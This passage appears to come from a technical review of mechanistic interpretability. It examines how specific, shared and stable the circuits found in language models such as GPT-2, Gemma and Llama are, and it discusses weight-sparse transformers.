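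Transfer scores can also mislead when two tasks have similar outputs. Mondorf and colleagues found that the copying circuit has a faithfulness of 0.64 on the swapping task, averaged over the whole output. But swapping changes only the first and last symbols, so most of the output is the same as for copying. At the positions where the two answers differ, faithfulness is 0.01. A test of transfer should therefore focus on outputs that differ between the tasks.

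Mondorf and colleagues also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every unit that belonged to either one. The union of the circuits for repeating and reversing a string performs "echo", which copies a string and repeats its last symbol, with 78% accuracy, although neither circuit can perform it alone. The union of the swapping and reversing circuits reaches 33% accuracy on shifting, which moves the first symbol to the end.

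This suggests that the circuits contain parts that can work together on a new task. But a union is larger than either circuit, and the extra units might help regardless of their original purpose. A useful control would be the union of the repeating circuit with an equal number of random units. Joining circuits can also reduce accuracy. The reversing circuit reaches up to 96% accuracy on its own task, but its union with the swapping circuit reaches only 45%.

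### An unrelated task as the baseline

Random sets are a lenient baseline, because a head that is important for one task may be important for many. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used an unrelated task as the baseline instead. They measured how often each head of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, was important on IOI prompts in English and in Chinese. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and a task about the past tense of English verbs.

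The difference of 0.24 is better evidence of something specific to IOI than the 0.72 alone. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many heads shared by English IOI and the past-tense task were also important for Chinese IOI, and suggest that these heads may be important for tasks in general. They used information flow routes, a method that tends to include such heads.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani tested specificity directly by ablating each task's circuit on every other task. They used two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They ran the tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and on Qwen3-4B.

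They score the units separately on each prompt, with either EAP-IG or RelP, and keep the top 10%. The task's circuit $S_T$ consists of the units that make the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. If each prompt's list has $k$ units, then

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{|S_T|}{k}.$$

Here "reuse" refers to different prompts of one task, not to different tasks. It is a measure of consistency.

For the other two measures, let $A_T(S)$ be the accuracy on task $T$ after ablation of a set $S$, and $A_T(\varnothing)$ the accuracy of the intact model. Necessity compares the circuit with a random set $R$ of matching capacity:

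$$\nu_T = \frac{A_T(R) - A_T(S_T)}{A_T(\varnothing)}.$$

The specificity gap compares it with the circuits of the other five tasks:

$$\sigma_T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{U \neq T} A_T(S_U) - A_T(S_T).$$

Suppose a model scores 90% on a task. Removing the task's own circuit lowers accuracy to 20%, removing a random set of components lowers it to 80%, and removing another task's circuit lowers it to 25% on average. Necessity is then high, at (80 − 20)/90 = 0.67, but the specificity gap is only 25 − 20 = 5 points.

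The component circuits in the study resemble this example. The table gives averages over all models and tasks, with the gaps in percentage points.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

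With EAP-IG, ablating a task's component circuit does far more damage than ablating random components, but no more than ablating another task's circuit. With RelP, the gap between ablating a task's own component circuit and another task's is small, but this is harder to interpret. Ablating a RelP component circuit does hardly more damage than ablating random components, so the circuit may have missed what matters for the task. Neuron circuits are clearly task-specific with both methods.

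Two prompts for the same task rely on nearly the same heads and MLP blocks but on largely different neurons within those blocks. With EAP-IG, median reuse is 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons.

The size of the gap also depends on circuit size and the choice of tasks. Neuron circuits become less specific as they grow, and with the top 30% of neurons the gaps fall to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP. Including both halves of ARC probably lowers the gap too, because they are very similar but each counts as one of the "other" tasks when the other half is tested. Boolean logic contributes little in some models because even the intact models barely do better than guessing at it.

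### Overlap against a matched baseline

Li and Subramani attribute the lack of specificity to overlap between circuits. Their counts of heads and MLP blocks also let us calculate a chance baseline that matches component types. The table shows this baseline for the EAP-IG circuit for IOI, compared with the average circuit for the other tasks.

| Model | Shared | Only in IOI | Only in other task | Overlap | Chance | Chance, types matched |
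|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 32 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 44 | 44 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

In Gemma, most of the overlap arises because the search selects nearly all of the 26 MLP blocks for every task. The circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical in the Gemma models, though the tasks have little in common. In Llama and Qwen, the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, which is a real effect but far less striking than it seems when compared with 0.04.

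For every pair of tasks except the two ARC tasks, the neuron circuits overlap by at most 0.19 in any model, and usually by close to zero. The circuits for the two ARC tasks overlap by 0.35 to 0.56.

### The shared core and the exclusive parts

Even when two tasks' circuits overlap heavily, some components belong to only one of them, and these might make that circuit specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested this by separately ablating the shared core and the exclusive parts of each pair of circuits. Ablating the core did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive parts harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. For Boolean logic, IOI and the colour questions, the exclusive parts were not very necessary even for their own task.

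In Gemma, this comparison is uneven because the core has about 20 components and each exclusive part has only two to four. In Llama-3.2-3B, the three sets are of similar size, but the core contains a large share of the model's MLP blocks, and removing those would hurt performance on almost any task. Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive components are either noise from the search or relevant parts that cannot support the task on their own.

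For addition, by contrast, ablating the circuit's exclusive part removes 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. So at least some component circuits contain a part that is specific to their task. The location of the components may matter. In the Gemma models, the top 1% of components for addition are mostly in the last few layers, whereas those for the other tasks are mostly in early and middle layers, where more of the later computation depends on them.

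In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 14 MLP blocks and three heads. If each circuit's heads and blocks had been chosen at random, all six would share about three blocks and almost certainly no heads. The search's preference for MLP blocks therefore doesn't fully explain the overlap.

Li and Subramani examined where the three heads attend from the last token of the prompt:

- Head 10 in layer 4 is an attention sink. It gives 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text and about 10% to the body of the prompt.
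- Head 18 in layer 15 gives 74% to the body of the prompt. It puts 34% on the digits in addition, 47% on the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% on the names in IOI.
- Head 21 in layer 9 divides its attention between the beginning marker and the prompt. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.

The sink is probably common support. Head 18 looks like reuse, since it seems to perform a general operation that fetches whatever tokens the task is about. Attention patterns alone cannot confirm this, because the head might write unrelated information for digits and for names, which would be co-location. Nobody has yet analysed what the 14 MLP blocks do.

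The list also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani found that the scores of EAP-IG and RelP agree best in the Llama models, with rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.61. Even there, the component circuits that the two methods find for the same task overlap by only 0.15 to 0.45, about as much as the circuits that one method finds for different tasks.

### Why some neuron circuits fail

IOI is an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its circuit leaves accuracy on IOI unchanged. An experiment with learned features in Gemma 2 2B suggests that this is because the important features differ between prompts. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that were important on at least half of the IOI prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, reducing its probability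 by a factor of more than 100,000.

They conclude that the features common to most IOI prompts represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A circuit that keeps only the features most prompts share therefore loses the ones that solve the task. Listing the units separately for each prompt would keep those features, but then no single set of units would be the IOI circuit.

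Otherwise, feature circuits and neuron circuits gave similar results in Gemma 2 2B. The table shows averages over the six tasks, with the gap expressed as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy.

| Units | Reuse across prompts | Specificity gap | Units in the average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% | −0.2% | about 23 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

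The feature circuits are ten times smaller than the neuron circuits and somewhat more consistent, mostly because of the results on addition. Autoencoders with four times as many features did not improve consistency on the three tasks Li and Subramani tried. The autoencoders' error terms contain 6% to 53% of the variance, depending on the layer, and every ablation left them intact.

### A flaw in the method or real reuse?

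Li and Subramani consider two readings of these results. If every task should have its own circuit, the lack of specificity is a failure of circuit discovery. But models may have learned general operations that serve many tasks, in which case the shared core is worth studying in its own right. They do not choose between these readings, and the experiments support a different one for each kind of sharing.

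| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Two tasks' circuits contain the same component | Some kind of sharing, or a search that favours this type of component |
| The overlap disappears when neurons replace MLP blocks | Co-location, if each task uses the same neurons from prompt to prompt |
| Ablating a component harms many unrelated tasks | Common support, or several functions located in one component |
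| A shared component responds to an intervention in one task as it does in another | Reuse |

Co-location probably explains much of the overlap between circuits in MLP blocks. Addition and science questions depend on many of the same blocks but on different neurons in them, and ablating the neurons for one task harms performance on the other much less. In this case, most of the overlap comes from treating whole blocks as units.

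However, the neuron results cannot rule out the other two kinds of sharing. Median reuse is 3.9%, so even prompts from the same task have few neurons in common, which limits how much two tasks could share. EAP-IG and RelP also give a score of zero to any neuron that has the same activation on the prompt and the contrast prompt, so the neuron circuits can omit common support that the model depends on.

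Only Merullo and colleagues' intervention gives direct evidence of reuse. They changed a signal in one task and saw the effect they had predicted from another task's circuit. Li and Subramani's ablations show how much removing a component hurts performance, but not whether the component does the same thing in each task.

### A shared circuit for judging text

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) claims to have found a shared core that is specific to a family of tasks, those in which a model judges text. Feldhus and colleagues studied five such tasks, including judging grammaticality, the similarity of two sentences, and the rating of reviews. They wanted to know why the same model can rate a text well on a scale from 1 to 5 and then reject it when asked for a yes or no.

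In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of the tasks share about half of their components or more. Feldhus and colleagues also found separate circuits for the rating and yes-or-no versions of each task. They call the part that both circuits share the "latent evaluator" and the remaining parts "task formatters". For grammaticality, three of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to the evaluator, nine only to the rating version and five only to the yes-or-no version. The formatters are mostly in later layers, which suggests that the model first forms a judgement and then converts it into the requested format.

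To see whether the evaluator is specific to judging, they zero-ablated it and tested the model's factual knowledge. As a control, they ablated the same number of heads and MLP blocks, chosen at random from outside the evaluator. The table gives the accuracy on clinical questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Evaluator | Intact | Without evaluator | Without random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
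| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLP blocks | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLP blocks | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLP blocks | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLP blocks | 79% | 82% | 80% |

Feldhus and colleagues count the evaluator as separate from factual knowledge if ablating it does no more damage than ablating the random set. Every model except Gemma-3-12B meets this standard, but an evaluator can meet it without being specific, because random sets can include early MLP blocks that nearly every task needs. Without its evaluator, Qwen2.5-7B loses 30 points on the clinical questions, and Llama-3.1-8B falls from 78.5% to 47.5% on a true-or-false test of factual claims, which is no better than guessing.

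The two larger modular models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, provide better evidence. Removing two or three blocks leaves their factual knowledge almost intact, but Feldhus and colleagues report that it makes their performance on judging tasks collapse. Measuring a specificity gap would also require finding circuits for the knowledge tests and testing how ablating them affects the judging tasks. High overlap among judging tasks could occur with or without such a gap, because it shows only that the model processes these tasks similarly.

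### Subtracting other effects

Researchers can also try to remove the parts of a circuit that aren't specific to its task while isolating it, instead of testing the finished circuit. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a prompt usually exercises several skills at once. For example, a dataset meant to test induction may also contain arithmetic, and a search that preserves the model's output will then keep components for both skills.

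They use ACDC to find circuits in GPT-2 small for three versions of each text. The original contains the skill. A "background" version shows what other skills in the text contribute, and a "self" version shows what the last token alone would predict, such as "Bacon" after "Francis". A path $\pi$ through the model counts towards the skill only if it is in the circuit for the original text and in neither of the others. Over $N$ samples, its effect is

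$$\text{Eff}(\pi) = \frac{\#\{\text{samples with } \pi \in G_{\text{orig}},\ \pi \notin G_{\text{bkg}},\ \pi \notin G_{\text{self}}\}}{N}.$$

If a path appears in 80 of 100 original circuits, but in 50 of those 80 cases also appears in one of the other two circuits, its effect is (80 − 50)/100 = 0.3. The paths whose effect is above a set threshold form the skill's graph.

To treat paths separately, Chen and colleagues have to divide up the MLP blocks, which apply a nonlinear function to the sum of their inputs. They write the output for inputs $a$ and $x$ as

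$$\text{mlp}(a + x) = \text{mlp}(a) + \text{mlp}(x) + C,$$

where $C$ is whatever is needed to make the two sides equal. Take a neuron that computes $\max(0, a + x)$, with $a = 2$ and $x = -1$. Its output is 1, while the separate terms are 2 and 0, so $C$ is −1. The correction can thus be as large as the output itself, and it belongs to neither path. The division is exact as arithmetic, but the paths leave out what the inputs do in combination.

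When Chen and colleagues removed the 466 induction paths from a circuit, the predicted token changed on almost all samples, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. They found the same for the paths of two other skills, attending to the previous token and learning from examples in the prompt. These results show that the paths matter, but comparing them with random paths again tests only necessity. Removing each skill's paths also changed almost all predictions on samples of the other skills. The specificity gap would therefore be small, though these three skills are a hard test because the more complex ones build on the simpler ones.

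Subtraction also removes every path that the skill and the background both use. The method is meant to remove common support, but it can also remove paths that the skill needs. If induction and another skill in the text use a previous token head in the same way, the method can discard that head's path, even though induction doesn't work without it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining paths cannot reproduce the model's output by themselves. The usual tests of faithfulness therefore do not apply to them.

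## Testing whether the circuit is the only one

Even when a circuit is specific to one task, other circuits can sometimes perform that task too. If a second search finds a different circuit that passes the same tests, we can't call the first one *the* circuit for the behaviour. Claims about sharing also become uncertain, because the overlap between two tasks depends on which circuit we choose for each.

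### Counting every circuit in a small network

A very small network, unlike a language model, has few enough subgraphs to list them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of its inputs. They listed every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output, ran each one with everything else removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

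They then tried to explain each circuit as a set of logic gates. A neuron counts as a gate if some cut-off divides its activations into 0s and 1s that fit the gate's definition. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. A cut-off of 0.3 makes the neuron an OR gate, and a cut-off of 0.7 makes it an AND gate. Because of choices like this, the 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

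Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One can compute exclusive or as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, then swapped those neurons' activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each could be placed in the network in many ways, 159 in total. So even a test that intervenes on internal steps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

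The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because a network with more to compute has less spare capacity. Sharing components between tasks may therefore limit how many circuits each task has.

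The counts are high partly because the tests are easy to pass. Exclusive or has only four input combinations, and the method does not exclude a circuit that is just another circuit plus a useless connection. But the problem also occurs beyond logic gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that any valid explanation may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Learning how the network computes its answer requires stricter criteria, and choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

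### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. After each search, they added the overlap penalty for the edges it had found to DiscoGP's loss, with weight $\lambda_o$. Keeping an edge outside the earlier circuit then adds $\lambda_s/|E|$ to the loss, from the penalty on circuit size, while keeping an edge from the earlier circuit adds $(\lambda_s+\lambda_o)/|E|$. The search can still choose an edge from the earlier circuit, but only if that lowers the other loss terms enough to offset the larger penalty.

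For IOI, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. Removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The two circuits share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other datasets, mostly about grammar, the pairs overlapped by 5% to 11%.

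Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. But two random sets of the same sizes as the IOI circuits would share

$$\frac{1158 \times 1289}{32491} \approx 46$$

edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The actual number is twice the average, even though the penalty discouraged sharing. This is also the least similar IOI pair that they report. In a separate series of penalised searches, the first two circuits shared 213 edges, about eight times as many as chance would produce. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points shared 292, about eleven times as many, for an overlap of 18.5%.

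The least similar pair is much more alike at the level of nodes, where the overlap is 64%. Chance alone would produce most of this overlap, because each circuit contains about 70% of the nodes, and random sets of that size would overlap by 54%. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect the nodes.

Removing the first circuit leaves all of the second circuit's edges except the 96 they share, yet the model then does no better than guessing. This suggests that the two circuits are not independent routes to the answer. The second circuit may need some of those 96 edges to work, or it may give the right answer only when most of the model is switched off. Removing only the 96 shared edges would help decide between these possibilities.

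### What changes from run to run

Chen and colleagues also ran the penalised search 20 times. Together the 20 circuits contained 7,382 different edges, but only 11 of these were in every circuit. They conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

However, the number of edges common to all runs is a strict measure of overlap. If a search selects an edge 90% of the time, the chance that the edge appears in all 20 circuits is only 12%. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. The number of common edges in the actual runs fell to 11 after sixteen runs and stayed there. With everything else set to zero, the model still got over 90% of the prompts right. By the standard that Chen and colleagues apply to their circuits, these 11 edges are a common core.

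Other search methods also give varying results. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visits the heads of a layer. For Edge Pruning, they changed the random seed and compared two losses, one that matches the model's probabilities for all tokens and one that rewards only the right answer. The number of runs affects the last two columns, so the table is best for comparing the two versions of each method.

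| Search on IOI | Accuracy | Edges per circuit | In every circuit | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, no overlap penalty | 99.95% | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| DiscoGP, overlap penalty | 99.59% | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |
| ACDC, interchange ablation | 90.75% | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 87.50% | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning, all tokens | 96.95% | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning, right answer only | 98.65% | 320 | 35 | 644 |

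With interchange ablation, about half of an average ACDC circuit appears in every run, compared with 14% for zero ablation. Edge Pruning is much more consistent when it has to match all the model's probabilities. Chen and colleagues attribute this to edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. But a search that ignores the rest of the output is also less constrained to follow the model's own way of finding the name. EAP involves no randomness, yet its IOI circuits changed when Chen and colleagues replaced only the names in the prompts.

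*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes instability to three steps that any such search must perform: scoring the parts on each prompt, combining the scores over a finite set of prompts, and deciding which parts to keep. Even exact scores vary between prompts. The later steps can turn small changes in the scores into different circuits, as when two edges with scores of 0.101 and 0.099 fall on either side of a cut-off at 0.1. Part of the variation is therefore due to the method. Wu and colleagues developed CEAP, an alternative to EAP-IG. Its circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's and at least as stable across resampled prompts.

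Circuits with different edges can behave alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated its ACDC searches on three independent samples of prompts for each range of token frequency. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a given range. But a circuit from one sample was on average 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on another sample's prompts as on its own. In all but the smallest model, the edges selected in at least three of the study's five conditions were nearly as accurate as a full circuit. The most widely shared edges include most of the connections between previous token heads and induction heads. These results are consistent with a single copying mechanism surrounded by interchangeable edges.

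*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied nearly everything else about the search, including its objective, the ablation, the contrast prompts and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations for IOI in GPT-2 small, 7,561 produced a circuit. Pairs of these circuits overlapped by 14% on average, about 45 times the chance level for circuits of median size, but the median overlap was only 4%. The median is low partly because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit with 10 edges can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller, and about 18% of the pairs combine these two sizes.

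More seriously, the circuits support different conclusions. Mahale classified each by whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed. For random circuits of the same sizes, 38% of pairs differed, so the searches do find something, but two competent researchers could easily report that IOI happens in different parts of the model. Resampling the prompts barely changed how often such summaries differed. A circuit can therefore look stable across random seeds and still depend on the researcher's other choices.

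Mahale also compared which prompts the circuits got right, and found agreement barely above chance at every size. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, which contradicts the interpretation that there is a single mechanism. The low agreement is weak evidence for the smallest circuits, because they were right only 51% of the time and circuits that are nearly guessing would not be expected to agree. But the larger circuits were up to 95% accurate, and their errors also fell on largely different prompts. The two studies are compatible if resampling the prompts doesn't change which mechanism the search finds, but changing the ablation or the objective can.

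### A theorem about matching circuits

Chen and colleagues argue that multiple circuits are to be expected in a large model, and they support this with a theorem. In plain words, it makes four assumptions:

- On a given prompt, each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, regardless of which other edges are present.
- There are two sets of edges with little overlap whose contributions add up to nearly the same total on every prompt.
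- The full model's preferred answer leads by at least some margin $\gamma$.
- No logit in either circuit differs from the full model's by $\gamma/2$ or more.

Both circuits therefore give the model's answer on every prompt. If that answer leads by 2 and no logit moves by more than 0.9, it still leads by at least 0.2.

The theorem doesn't show that GPT-2 has two such circuits, because its second assumption provides a matching pair and its fourth ensures that both circuits are faithful. To argue that matching pairs exist, Chen and colleagues divide the possible outputs into small boxes. If there are more circuits of a given size than boxes, at least two must have outputs in the same box. With enough circuits per box, two in the same box must also have little overlap.

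The proof counts one edge per head or MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than $10^{46}$ circuits of any one size. Suppose we describe the output on each prompt by a single logit difference and distinguish only ten levels of it. Then 46 prompts give $10^{46}$ boxes, which is more than the number of circuits, so the proof no longer guarantees that two circuits share a box. Counting all 32,491 edges would allow more prompts, but describing the output more fully would quickly reduce that number. Two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but both may disagree with the model. The first assumption is also doubtful, because removing 96% of the edges changes the input of nearly every later component.

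### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges for the smallest subset that could still perform IOI. They found a three-edge circuit that is right on 86.7% of the prompts when everything else is set to zero. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output.

Head 10.7 is a strange head to find in such a circuit because it is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. To test this effect, Wang and colleagues took the internal state at a name just after the first MLP block and applied the head's copying matrices with the sign reversed. The name's logit was then among the top five 98% of the time. Their calculation follows almost the same route as the three-edge circuit, so the circuit should suppress names, including the correct one.

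The circuit probably works by counting names. Its head receives no input to its queries or keys, so it attends to every token equally. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, so each gets 1/14 of the attention. Suppose full attention to a name would lower its logit by 7. "Mary" occurs once, so its logit falls by 0.5, while "John" occurs twice and its logit falls by 1, so the circuit favors "Mary". The circuit would fail only when the head suppresses the right name more than twice as strongly per occurrence as the repeated one, which could account for its errors.

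If this is correct, the circuit solves the task by a mechanism that the full model does not use. In the full model, the head's queries and keys direct its attention to the right name, and the head makes that name less likely to be the answer. Zero ablation stops the queries and keys from directing attention this way, so the same head helps the circuit choose the right name. This is an inference from what is known about the head, but it would be easy to test. If both names occur twice, the circuit should do no better than chance, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the full model still preferred the right name in 77% of such cases.

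Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model.

| Edges removed | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input to first MLP block | 99.9% |
| First MLP block to values of 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 to output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But the three edges form a chain, so cutting any one stops the signal that runs through all three. The single removals therefore show that the full model doesn't need the chain, as one would expect if the chain works only in isolation.

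The collapse after a second cut is harder to understand. Once the first cut removes the edge from head 10.7 to the output, the head can affect the answer only through the few components that come after it. Yet cutting part of its value input then lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. Breaking the chain cannot explain this drop, because the chain was already broken. The result needs an independent check before anyone builds on it.

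When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI. When they searched separately on prompts with each order of names, it did find such circuits. They infer that the three edges seem essential only because IOI mixes two tasks. However, splitting the prompts also makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in one half, as in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", and always the second name in the other half. A circuit can therefore copy the name from a fixed position without detecting which name occurs twice.

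### Several mechanisms or several subgraphs

Chen and colleagues believe that the model really has many mechanisms for one task. They distinguish these from backup heads, which supposedly take over only after damage, because the edges of all the circuits they found are active when the model runs normally. Zero ablation alone doesn't explain the variation, since Edge Pruning uses interchange ablation and still finds quite different circuits when it is rewarded only for the right answer. Some multiplicity is almost certainly real. Rai and colleagues found variants of IOI whose circuits fail on each other's prompts, which suggests that the model handles some kinds of prompt differently.

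An edge that is active in the full model may have a different function in the circuit, as head 10.7 probably does. Choosing among 32,491 edges until the circuit outputs the right name is a form of training, and it can assemble a working mechanism from parts that do other things in the full model. Pruning can create similar artefacts even in models trained to have few connections. A test that checks only which of two names has the higher probability will not detect these artefacts.

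There is strong evidence that a circuit search does not have a unique result and that many edges in a circuit can be exchanged for others. The evidence that GPT-2 has many separate mechanisms for the same IOI prompt is much weaker. The best evidence for this would be two circuits that work the same way inside the full model as in isolation, and nobody has shown this for the low-overlap pairs.

Unstable edges limit what the overlap between two tasks' circuits can show. If two searches for the same task overlap by 18.5%, an overlap of 15% between two tasks is no evidence that the tasks use different edges. This is less of a problem for whole components, since Li and Subramani found that largely the same ones recur from prompt to prompt.

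### A routine for checking stability

1. Repeat the search with one thing changed at a time: the random seed, the order in which it visits the heads, and the sample of prompts. Three repetitions are a reasonable minimum. With three samples per condition, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* could reliably detect small differences in overlap in four of its five models.
2. Compare circuits of equal size, and report their overlap next to the chance level.
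3. Count how often each edge appears, and test the circuit made of edges that appear in most runs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, such a majority vote raised accuracy by about five percentage points. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a stricter version to image classifiers and leaves undecided any component whose chance of selection is not clearly above a threshold. Over 40 seeds, its circuits overlapped by 97% on average. This makes the result reproducible, but it doesn't rule out other circuits that work equally well.
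4. Run each circuit on the prompts used to find the others, and keep only its selected edges. If a circuit gets to keep every outgoing edge of its components, it can seem far more accurate than it is. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.
5. Search once more with a penalty on the edges already found. If an alternative turns up, check whether it also matches the model's probabilities for other tokens and still works under a different ablation.
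6. Compare what the main heads attend to when the alternative runs alone and when the full model runs. If the patterns differ, the alternative shows what the model's parts can do, but probably not how the model performs the task.
7. Repeat the whole analysis with other defensible settings, and report how many of them lead to the same conclusion about the mechanism.

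## Training a model whose circuits share less

All the methods so far start from a trained model and try to separate circuits that training has mixed together. One can also change the training so that the model's parts have fewer connections and less opportunity to serve several tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero.

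### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues train models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training update, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which they call channels. Spreading one concept over many channels would leave too few connections for the model's other computations.

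The nodes in these circuits are as small as possible: single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single reads from or writes to a residual channel. Every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask over the nodes, the same at all token positions, to minimise the prediction loss on the task plus a penalty on the number of nodes. They mean-ablated every excluded node, setting it to its average over the pretraining data. They then took the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, at which the right continuation typically gets a probability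 of about 86%. They also rescaled the circuit's final logits before measuring the loss, but say they are unsure whether this step is principled.

They chose mean ablation because a variable's name is the same in a prompt and its contrast prompt, so interchange ablation would miss parts such as the one that copies the name.

At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of this difference may come from how size is measured. Gao and colleagues select nodes but mainly measure size by counting edges. A circuit connecting ten channels to ten neurons has 100 edges in a dense model, but perhaps only a handful in a sparse one.

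The circuits are sufficient for their tasks by construction, since pruning stops only at the target loss. They are also necessary, since ablating a circuit's nodes in the full model severely damaged performance on its task. Neither test measures how the ablation affects the other 19 tasks, so the results do not show that each circuit is specific to its task.

### The circuit that closes strings

The clearest example is the circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quote. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and performs the task almost perfectly. It works in four steps:

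1. The embeddings of the two opening tokens, a parenthesis followed by a double quote and a parenthesis followed by a single quote, write to separate residual channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block read these channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
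3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector's output as its key. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and ignores the tokens in between.
4. The same head uses the classifier's output as its value and copies it to the last position. A positive value raises the logit of the double closing quote, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

To check that the query can be treated as a constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value on all pretraining text. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as zeroing the head's output did.

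The circuit also allows a rare direct measurement of how much its parts could be shared. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, whereas two neurons alone in GPT-2 small have 3,072 weights in total. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges. Its parts could contribute to other behaviours through the other 32, but the edge count doesn't establish that they do. Some of those edges may exist only because the training procedure avoids leaving any neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights.

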